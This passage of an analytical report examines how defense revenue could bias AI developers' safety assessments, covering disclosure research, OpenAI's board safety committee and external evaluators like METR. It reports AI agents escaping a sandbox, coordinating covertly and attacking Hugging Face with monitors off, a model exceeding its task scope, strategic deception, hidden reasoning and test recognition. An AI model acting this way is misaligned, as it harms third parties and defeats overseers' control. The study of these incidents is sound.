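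On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether it is accurate. But a company that misleads investors in such a filing can be liable for their losses, so the filing is stronger evidence than a blog post.

The filing gives detailed financial figures. Rijo reports that revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of the half-year figure, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, and more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months, including about 250 that each brought in at least $10 million.

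Much less information is available on government sales. Contracts with government agencies make up less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026), which draws on Reuters' reading of the prospectus before it was published. Press accounts of the filing give no separate figure for the Pentagon. One percent of revenue is about $46 million for all of 2025 and about $163 million for the first half of 2026 alone, so "less than 1%" could mean very different amounts. The figure may also exclude sales that reach agencies through cloud and defense firms.

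Anthropic had already disclosed a better figure in court. In a March 2026 declaration, its head of public sector wrote that the company had expected more than half a billion dollars in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales* (2026). He added that the annual rate had grown fourfold between December and January. These numbers may still be consistent with the prospectus, since they were forecasts from before the blacklisting and the rest of the business has grown enormously since. But the public learned them only because Anthropic needed to show a judge how much it stood to lose.

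US accounting rules would force a separate figure only at a much higher level. A company must report the revenue from any single customer that supplies 10% or more of its total, and the whole federal government counts as one customer. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the threshold was

0.10 × $16.286 billion = $1.63 billion.

Anthropic could have sold the federal government $1.5 billion of AI in six months without triggering this rule. Above the threshold, it would have to publish the amount but not the customer's name, and the figure would combine sales to the Pentagon with sales to every civilian agency. Anthropic might also have to report separate figures for a defense division if it managed the division as its own segment and the division grew large enough. These rules make sense for investors, who mostly need to know whether losing one customer could ruin the company, but they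 are a poor guide to whether a contract matters to the people involved in a safety decision.

The risk disclosures reveal more. Anthropic warned that the federal order to stop using its models and the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk could cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions," according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company also listed changes in the government's view of Anthropic "or its technology" among the risks of selling to agencies. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) adds that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contract protections.

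Anthropic has told investors that officials' opinions of its technology can affect its revenue, and this incentive could bias a risk assessment. But investors have to find this disclosure in roughly 94 pages of risk factors, and Anthropic doesn't have to explain in a securities filing whether the incentive affected the people who score the tests.

### Two theories of how disclosure works

Disclosure could in theory help in two ways. Someone who learns that an adviser earns a commission can trust the advice less, so the final decision comes out about right even if the advice doesn't improve. An adviser who expects to have to reveal a commission may also turn it down, because people dislike looking biased.

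*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the first theory with jars of coins. Some participants guessed how much money was in each jar after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Others acted as advisers, who could study the jars up close and suggest a value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. Among the advisers who profited from high guesses, half the arrangements were disclosed to the guessers and half were secret. The averages, rounded to the nearest ten cents, were:

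| What the adviser was paid for | Advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| High guesses, kept secret | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Disclosure made the guessers more skeptical, and they guessed about $6.10 below the advice, compared with $3.40 under secrecy. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the average guess was still $1.30 higher with disclosure.

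The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount the advice, and may also feel that warning the listener has freed them from the duty to be impartial, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up by the same three researchers, again found that disclosure could make advice more biased. It also found that showing people unbiased advice alongside the biased advice was a partial remedy, because it helped them discount the biased advice.

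Later results are mixed. In a different advice experiment, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing advisers' interests neither hurt nor helped. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where professional norms required advisers to put clients first, apparently because it reminded them of the norm. Disclosure can therefore backfire but does not always do so, and the effect may be weaker among safety researchers with a strong professional culture than among students in the coin-guessing experiment.

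Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found more support for the second theory in *Nothing to Declare*. Advisers in earlier studies could not avoid their conflict of interest. In three experiments with real money, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose how to be paid. The advisers saw a whole grid of dots and helped someone who could see only a small part of it estimate how many were filled in. They could be paid for accurate estimates or for high ones. More of them chose to be paid for accuracy, which removed the conflict, when they would have to disclose their choice. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect, since advisers who avoided the conflict could then report that they had none.

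The laboratory stakes were only a few dollars, and turning down that amount is very different from turning down a $200 million contract. Outside the laboratory, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) found in *Let the Sunshine In* that doctors prescribed fewer branded drugs after Massachusetts required drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors. The same law restricted some gifts, so disclosure may not explain the whole drop.

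### Which theory fits an AI developer?

The coin guessers knew that their advisers wanted a high number, so they knew to guess lower. But a military contract could bias an assessment either way, so a reader who learns about Lab X's contract can't tell whether to adjust the score of 57 up or down. Even if she guessed the direction, she would have no basis for deciding how much to adjust the score.

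Information about the test would help her. If she knew that each volunteer had one attempt per task, she would have good reason to think 57 is too low, regardless of who paid for what. A second score from a team with no stake in the result would be even better, as the 2011 study also suggests.

Embarrassment looks more promising as a way for disclosure to reduce bias, but only for conflicts that a developer can avoid without giving up much. The four companies announced their 2025 agreements with some pride, so they are unlikely to give up defense work just because they have to disclose it. Consumers briefly punished OpenAI for its classified deal, but the company kept it. Smaller conflicts are easier to avoid. A developer can take an evaluator off customer briefings, or test the military version of its model before delivery, and still keep the whole contract.

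Voluntary disclosure also depends on readers treating silence as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people were not suspicious enough of senders who withheld information. If readers of safety reports respond similarly, a developer can omit embarrassing information without arousing enough suspicion. Requiring every developer to complete the same form would make omissions visible.

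### A sample entry

Lab X and the entry below are invented. The entry is based on annual revenue of $20 billion and would appear in the safety report for a model called X-5.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Customer | US Department of Defense, directly. Other defense customers buy X-5 through a cloud company. |
| Value | Ceiling of $200 million; $60 million received in the past four quarters. Renewal under negotiation. |
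| Share of revenue | 0.3% of the company's revenue; 45% of the government sales team's. |
| Model version | X-5 Defense, trained further on the customer's data. |
| Changed safeguards | Refuses fewer requests about targeting. The customer monitors use; Lab X does not see the logs. |
| Tests | Volunteers using the public X-5 completed 57 of 100 planning tasks, with one attempt each. Lab X has not run this test on X-5 Defense. |
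| Assessment staff involved | Two of 14 evaluators briefed the customer in the past year. Both worked on this assessment. |
| Annex | A reviewer with a security clearance has read the contract and all test results, and considers this entry accurate but incomplete on monitoring. |

The contract's value and share of revenue mostly help readers decide how closely to scrutinize the risk assessment. The disclosure also includes the contract's share of the sales team's revenue, because 0.3% of company revenue seems trivial even though somebody's job may depend on the contract.

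The lines about tests and staff are the most likely to change behavior. Both are embarrassing as they stand, and Lab X could fix them before publication by testing X-5 Defense and finding two other evaluators. Sah and Loewenstein gave their advisers the same choice between removing a problem and disclosing it, and these fixes are small enough that a company might make them. To write the safeguards line, the safety team would also have to find out what the sales team had agreed to.

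The annex would hold what Lab X can't publish, such as the military units involved, their missions, the exact refusal settings and any classified results. The reviewer would need the right to state publicly that the entry is misleading, without giving the secret reason. If Lab X could replace a reviewer who did so, the annex would add little.

Disclosure can undermine a firewall if it comes too early. Evaluators who read about a pending renewal on their own company's website will know what a delay could cost. Lab X should therefore publish the entry with the finished assessment, after the evaluators have signed off. It should update the entry whenever an amendment changes the model version or its safeguards, even if no new public model is due.

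### Security and commercial objections

The security objection is weak for the supplier and ceiling of large unclassified contracts, because the Pentagon already publishes them. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from seeing them again beside a revenue percentage. The objection is strong for a detailed list of changed refusals, which could help an adversary guess what the military uses the model for, or what a stolen copy would do. Listing only broad categories, such as "targeting" and "cyber operations", and leaving the details to the annex would reduce this risk. Harmless facts can also reveal a secret when combined, which is a good reason for the cleared reviewer to check the public entry before it comes out.

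Some contracts are so secret that a company can't admit they exist. US law lets technology companies report, in broad numerical bands, how many national security demands for customer data they receive. A developer could similarly report its total classified revenue as "$0 to $100 million" or "$100 million to $500 million", without listing customers. Readers couldn't link that revenue to a particular model, but they would know that the public list was incomplete.

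Companies would also object that rivals could work out their prices. Bands would help with this too, and delaying disclosure by a few months would protect live bids but barely hinder anyone studying past assessments. Naming evaluators would expose them to harassment and foreign spies, so the sample entry gives the number of evaluators instead.

The more troubling commercial objection is that disclosure may punish the wrong company. A developer that publishes an honest entry could lose customers to a rival that publishes nothing. Requiring every supplier to disclose would solve that problem, but embarrassment could still drive the more careful developers out of defense work, leaving the military to buy from the developers least bothered by it. That is a reason to design disclosures so that untested models and evaluators with conflicts of interest cause the embarrassment, while having a military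 customer is reported as an ordinary fact.

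## What can a board-level safety committee stop?

A committee of directors can block a model's release because directors outrank the chief executive. Firewalls and disclosure forms don't provide that power. If Lab X's chief executive wants to release the model that scored 57, the head of safety can object and readers can learn about the contract later, but neither can stop the release. The most developed example of a committee that can is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit board.

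### How the committee got its powers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 as an advisory body with four leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to review his own launches. Four months later, the board made the SSC an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists three other members, and Altman is not among them. Under the new arrangement, the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

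Its present powers rest on a deal with two states. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change in return for a set of commitments. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains four that matter here:

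- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit and reviews how the company develops and deploys models. A separate contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit that release.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information.
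- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

With the second power, a committee at Lab X could hold the model for another round of tests even though its result of 57 is below the threshold of 60. A company would then gain less by setting a convenient threshold or limiting its tests to keep the result under it.

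The fourth commitment is the most direct barrier to the influence of defense revenue in any developer's published rules. A director who voted to clear a model to save a Pentagon contract would break it. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that a well-armed democracy serves that end. The rule excludes money as a reason but allows the national-security argument that a military customer would make anyway. It also binds directors, not the managers who decide how long testing lasts.

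The memorandum doesn't define two key terms, "release" and "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published the contract that might define them. A model version trained further for one military customer may never have a public launch, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee has to approve it.

### Who can enforce the terms

Only the California Attorney General and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, and disputes between them go to the San Francisco Superior Court. An employee who thought managers had bypassed the committee could complain to the state but could not sue under the memorandum. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

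OpenAI can't withdraw from the California agreement without the state's written consent. That makes the SSC more durable than a safety framework, which a company can rewrite whenever it likes. The agreement is also backed by a regulator, as was the settlement that reduced bias at the Wall Street banks.

Enforcement still depends on what the states find out. California gets regular meetings with OpenAI's directors and managers, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control. No term requires OpenAI to tell the state when the committee clears a model over its staff's objections, or when ordinary members of the committee are replaced. The board could therefore replace members it found inconvenient without changing the committee's formal powers or notifying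 the state.

The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026 and had not appeared by early September, when Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, published a review of how OpenAI was keeping its commitments. The coalition includes Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept sue for the Pentagon contracts. The coalition asked OpenAI to state in the report when the committee had used its powers, how it learned of safety incidents, what staff it had, and whether it had reviewed the Pentagon contract.

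### Two requested delays

The best evidence that the committee has any effect comes from Kolter himself. He testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, and the wait had delayed the model. He added that nobody had pushed back.

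Kolter was under oath, and his account is specific enough to show that the power is more than nominal. He didn't say which models he meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether a large customer was waiting. Management might have accepted the requests because it respects the committee or because little was at stake. A week's delay to a minor model would be almost no evidence that management would accept a three-month delay to a model the Pentagon wanted by a fixed date.

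The informal requests may be the more useful power. A director at Lab X who asked how many attempts each volunteer had made would discover the weakness in the score of 57 without accusing anyone of bias. But she would need to know that the number of attempts matters, and to ask before the lab has promised the release date to a customer.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Not For Private Gain's account draws heavily on OpenAI's publications. From May 12, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were communicating through an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages that month but didn't understand what they meant. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that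 stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on July 7.

About 700 agents then took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code. About a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public, OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. The monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' written reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

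Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. If it didn't, staff could restart a hazardous test after a serious warning without telling the directors who are supposed to oversee such tests, and the remedy is a rule on what staff must report. If it did, the committee let the test go on, and the remedy is different directors or better advice. The early signs do look clearer now than they would have in June, though, and a committee that received a report of every anomaly would soon stop reading them.

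The committee's power to halt a release did not help, because OpenAI had not released these models. Its remit also covers development, but the briefings OpenAI described in 2024 concerned major launches and monitoring after release, and neither would have reached the committee in time. Military work has the same weakness, because a customer's engineers may use or help shape an experimental version months before anyone schedules a release review.

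There is no sign that defense revenue played any part in the incident. The incident is relevant here because a committee can't correct a biased judgment that nobody brings to it. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee the investigation. The company also slowed some of its work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited both the incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability, the highest in the company's safety framework.

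### A model that stayed on the shelf

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the company held it back because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. Press reports credit the company with the decision, and it isn't clear whether the committee ordered it, endorsed it or merely heard about it.

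The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a launch over safety. It is weaker evidence that the company would do so against its commercial interest, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions is also a poor product, and a dangerous one for an army. A harder test would be a model that was risky because it worked exactly as customers wanted, such as one that planned air strikes very well.

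### California goes to court

In November 2026 California sued both the company and the nonprofit over the testing that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

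The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, rather than on the memorandum. That may be good tactics, since those laws allow penalties and don't require the state to prove what a director was thinking. But the attorney general already had regular meetings with OpenAI and a written promise of "timely information" about its operations. If he still needed subpoenas and received redacted messages, the memorandum has not given him a clear view of the company's testing. The case may show whether the SSC had a clearer view, because the nonprofit is a defendant.

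### Who sits on the committee

On September 9, 2026, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He once led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, and he advises the US government's center for testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation states that in his government job he will recuse himself from model evaluations and from anything to do with OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by behavior that outsiders can verify.

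The table combines the membership that OpenAI announced in 2024 with Christiano's appointment, and assumes that nobody has left.

| Member | On the company's board too? | Background and business ties |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | No, observer | Machine learning professor |
| Paul Christiano | No, non-voting observer | Alignment researcher and government adviser |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer; owns shares in Cerebras, a supplier |
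| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Former general counsel of Sony |

Three of the committee's five members also sit on the company's board, so they would have a majority if the committee votes by simple majority. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors sit on both boards. Christiano's appointment met the states' requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' site, calls this the bare minimum. Directors who sit on both boards hear about problems sooner, but they will have approved the company's sales plans before they judge its models.

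Not For Private Gain counted six OpenAI directors with commercial links to the company or its market, including the heads of the software firm Sierra, the digital bank Nubank and the bank BNY, all of which use OpenAI's models. Of the six, only D'Angelo appears in the table. A customer may want new models quickly and cheaply, and a supplier's shareholder gains when OpenAI grows. These interests could make a director lenient about any release. They are connected to the Pentagon only in that anything that hurts OpenAI's growth also hurts them.

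The nonprofit itself owns OpenAI shares worth close to $200 billion, so a government order that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the nonprofit about $10 billion that it could otherwise give away. Under the mission-only rule, directors must ignore that potential loss when they make safety decisions.

Time and staff probably matter more than any of these ties. The members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety". Yet the California memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of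 charge. The nonprofit's board settles disputes over what is reasonable, so if the committee has no analysts, it may be because it never asked for them.

Without its own staff, the committee depends on the people it oversees, and several of them have left. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks that same month, which OpenAI disputes. The safety framework in force in early September dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not mention the committee's right to halt a model that is under every threshold.

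Directors who rely on management's summary are most exposed to defense-revenue bias when the subject is military uplift, because it involves classified tasks and customized versions of models.

### Is a general on the committee a problem?

Nakasone is the only member whose background is specifically military. He has spent most of his career among the people OpenAI now sells to. He might share their sense of urgency, trust their promises about how they will use a model, or find it awkward to tell old colleagues their delivery is late. None of this requires a financial interest, and nobody has shown that it has affected any of his decisions.

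There is a strong case for having him on the committee. OpenAI (2024) justified his appointment by citing his knowledge of cybersecurity, and the worst known failure during the committee's tenure was a cyberattack. As a former commander, he can judge whether a test resembles what officers actually do, which complements a machine learning professor's ability to judge whether it is statistically sound. He can also judge whether a customer will keep its promise of human control when an operations center is busy. If he still holds a security clearance, he may also be the only member able to read the parts of a contract that the public can't see.

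Research on military backgrounds in business is mildly reassuring. Benmelech and Frydman (2015) found in *Military CEOs* that chief executives who had served in the armed forces invested more cautiously and were less likely to be involved in corporate fraud. But most of those executives ran companies with no special tie to the military, and financial caution doesn't establish independence from a former employer. A sensible compromise would let Nakasone advise on military uplift and question the testers, while only members without defense ties vote on versions built for the Pentagon. This would leave four of the committee's five members voting.

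### Other developers' boards

Among the four companies with 2025 Pentagon agreements, only OpenAI is publicly known to have a board safety committee that can stop a release. Anthropic's 2025 policy only required executives to inform the board of their decision. A separate trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, which may make that board more independent than OpenAI's even without a safety committee. The directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, oversee AI as one of many risks in a very large business. xAI has announced nothing comparable.

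### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing, also a defense contractor, has a longer record. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In August 2019 the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the design, manufacture and operation of its aircraft. Its first chairman was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

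On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon, but nobody died. Boeing's workers had removed the panel during production and put it back without its four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. In February 2024, a group of experts that the Federal Aviation Administration had convened before the blowout reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff on safety culture.

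After more than four years of board-level attention, Boeing still had no reliable way of recording that someone had opened up a fuselage. One accident can't show how effective the committee was, because serious airliner accidents are so rare and nobody knows what it prevented. But the case does show how far removed directors can be from the work they oversee. Boeing's directors could study reports on safety culture while, several layers below them, a job went ahead without the required paperwork. OpenAI's directors were similarly far removed from its agents, which exchanged messages for weeks.

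### What the courts require of directors

Delaware law, which governs most large US companies, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's central risks. Stockholders can sue if the board set up no system for reporting those risks, or if it had a system and knowingly ignored the warnings. These suits are hard to win because stockholders must prove bad faith, not just negligence.

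Three decisions made the duty more concrete for safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. The Clovis Oncology decision, later that year, concerned a drug company whose prospects depended mainly on a lung cancer treatment. Stockholders alleged that managers had inflated the results of its clinical trial by counting responses that the trial's rules excluded, and that the directors had ignored signs of this. That suit also went forward. The case closely parallels an AI developer's situation, since the managers were reporting test results for a product they hoped to sell.

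In the Boeing case (2021), the court accepted for the purposes of the suit that no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety before the crashes. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

These rulings give directors a strong reason to create a safety committee and keep minutes, but a weaker reason to make the committee effective. A board that receives and discusses regular reports has usually met its duty, even if it then decides badly. Directors face the greatest legal risk once they have received a clear warning. The duty is also enforced mainly by stockholders, who tend to sue after a disaster has cost them money. A lenient assessment that helped win a defense contract would cost them nothing until something went wrong.

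### What bank risk committees have achieved

Banks allow a comparison across many firms. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored more than 70 US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. The score was based on whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and whether the board's risk committee had relevant experience and met often. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. From 1995 to 2010, higher scores went with smaller losses on a bank's worst trading days in the following year.

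Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns during the financial crisis than banks where that officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This supports having Lab X's head of safety report directly to the board.

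Both studies have a selection problem. A bank may hire a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious, in which case it would have come through the crisis well without one. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by following the same banks over time, but a bank that grows more cautious may change its lending and its risk staff together.

The Dodd-Frank Act provided a better test of whether risk oversight reduces risk. It required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that already had these with banks that had to add them, before and after the change. It also compared banks just above and just below the thresholds. It found no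 evidence that either requirement reduced risk.

The two sets of results can both be right. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the risk staff had and how active they were, while Dodd-Frank mostly required banks to have a committee and an officer. A reluctant bank can meet that requirement without listening to either.

The null result also has a more charitable reading. Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, likewise found that a new committee didn't lower risk on average. They argued that a good committee's purpose is to keep a bank at its chosen level of risk, which may be high. By the same logic, the number of releases the SSC delays is a poor measure of its quality. A better measure would be how often the assessments it approves prove accurate when someone else repeats the tests or when the model is in use.

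Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, shows why staff matter. Its board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, so the directors were plainly worried. But for about eight months of that year the bank had no chief risk officer, the senior executive whose full-time job would have been to tell them which risks needed attention.

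## How independent are today's outside evaluators?

Directors on a safety committee get most of their information from managers. An external evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims, could give them a second source. At Lab X, it could rerun the planning tasks and publish its own score. An evaluator's value depends on who invites it, what it can see and whether it can publish unwelcome results.

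### What private evaluators do

Two of the best-known private evaluators are METR and Apollo Research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo looks for "scheming", in which a model deceives its developers or pursues hidden goals. Both depend on developers for early access to models and internal information.

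Outside evaluators test some models before release. METR's *Updates* lists such tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September. Evaluators also attack companies' internal defenses. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and another later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Evaluators also review a developer's written argument that its models are safe enough.

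Outside evaluators do sometimes report unfavorable findings. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it deceived people strategically at a high rate, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic published this advice in its own safety report and released a later version, saying it had largely fixed the problem. But Apollo's role was only advisory, so Anthropic itself decided whether the fix was good enough.

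### Money and access

METR falls outside the auditee-pays model, in which the organization being examined chooses and pays its examiner. It is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its backers also include Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can operate without developers' fees.

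METR needs developers' cooperation. They give it large amounts of free model use, which it relies on for engineering and research as well as evaluations. It also competes with them for staff. METR's founder, writing online as elizabethbarnes, said the organization was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". If Lab X invited METR to check its score of 57, METR would lose no income by reporting a higher score, but it might not be invited to test the next model.

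### What METR could check in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic asked METR to review the argument.

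According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official review began on August 20 and lasted about ten weeks. A small METR team received the unredacted draft, a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic also let the team talk to Apollo about its tests of the early version.

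METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its conclusion would depend on. Two of them were that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability and that METR's access was good enough to draw out the model's best performance. To catch misstatements, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers.

METR had to take much on trust. When it published, it had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models helped to show how much more capable the new model could be, but METR couldn't directly verify them. It relied on Anthropic's statement that no whistleblower had reported a breach related to sabotage. METR couldn't publish the checklist answers, so readers had to trust its reading of them.

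### A correction that came from a question

The most useful exchange was about the model's written reasoning, which staff and automated monitors check for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down such intentions, it may learn to leave them out while still acting on them, and the monitors would then detect nothing wrong.

Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that anyone tried to mislead METR. Anthropic seems not to have checked its reassuring answer closely until an outsider questioned it, and outside review is well suited to catching that kind of error.

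METR and Anthropic still disagreed on some points. METR thought that Opus 4 could do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, and that it might recognize some tests and behave better during them. METR concluded that Anthropic had overstated what its tests could rule out. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the final version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic dealt with more issues than the difference between these counts, because some issues in the final version were new.

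METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was low. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's conduct, but because they agreed on the main conclusion, the pilot couldn't show how Anthropic would have responded if METR had judged its model dangerous.

### Tougher reviews in 2026

METR's later reviews were less comfortable for Anthropic. The next, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR a second version during the review, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to match.

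In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

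Anthropic planned revisions, and METR updated its review to cover them. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the support for the conclusion inadequate. METR could publish that judgment but couldn't make Anthropic produce better evidence.

METR also ran a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

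In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) returned to a lighter kind of review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarized the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

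The terms of METR's work have varied a great deal, and not always in the direction of more independence:

| Engagement | What METR could see | What the company could do to METR's text |
|---|---|---|
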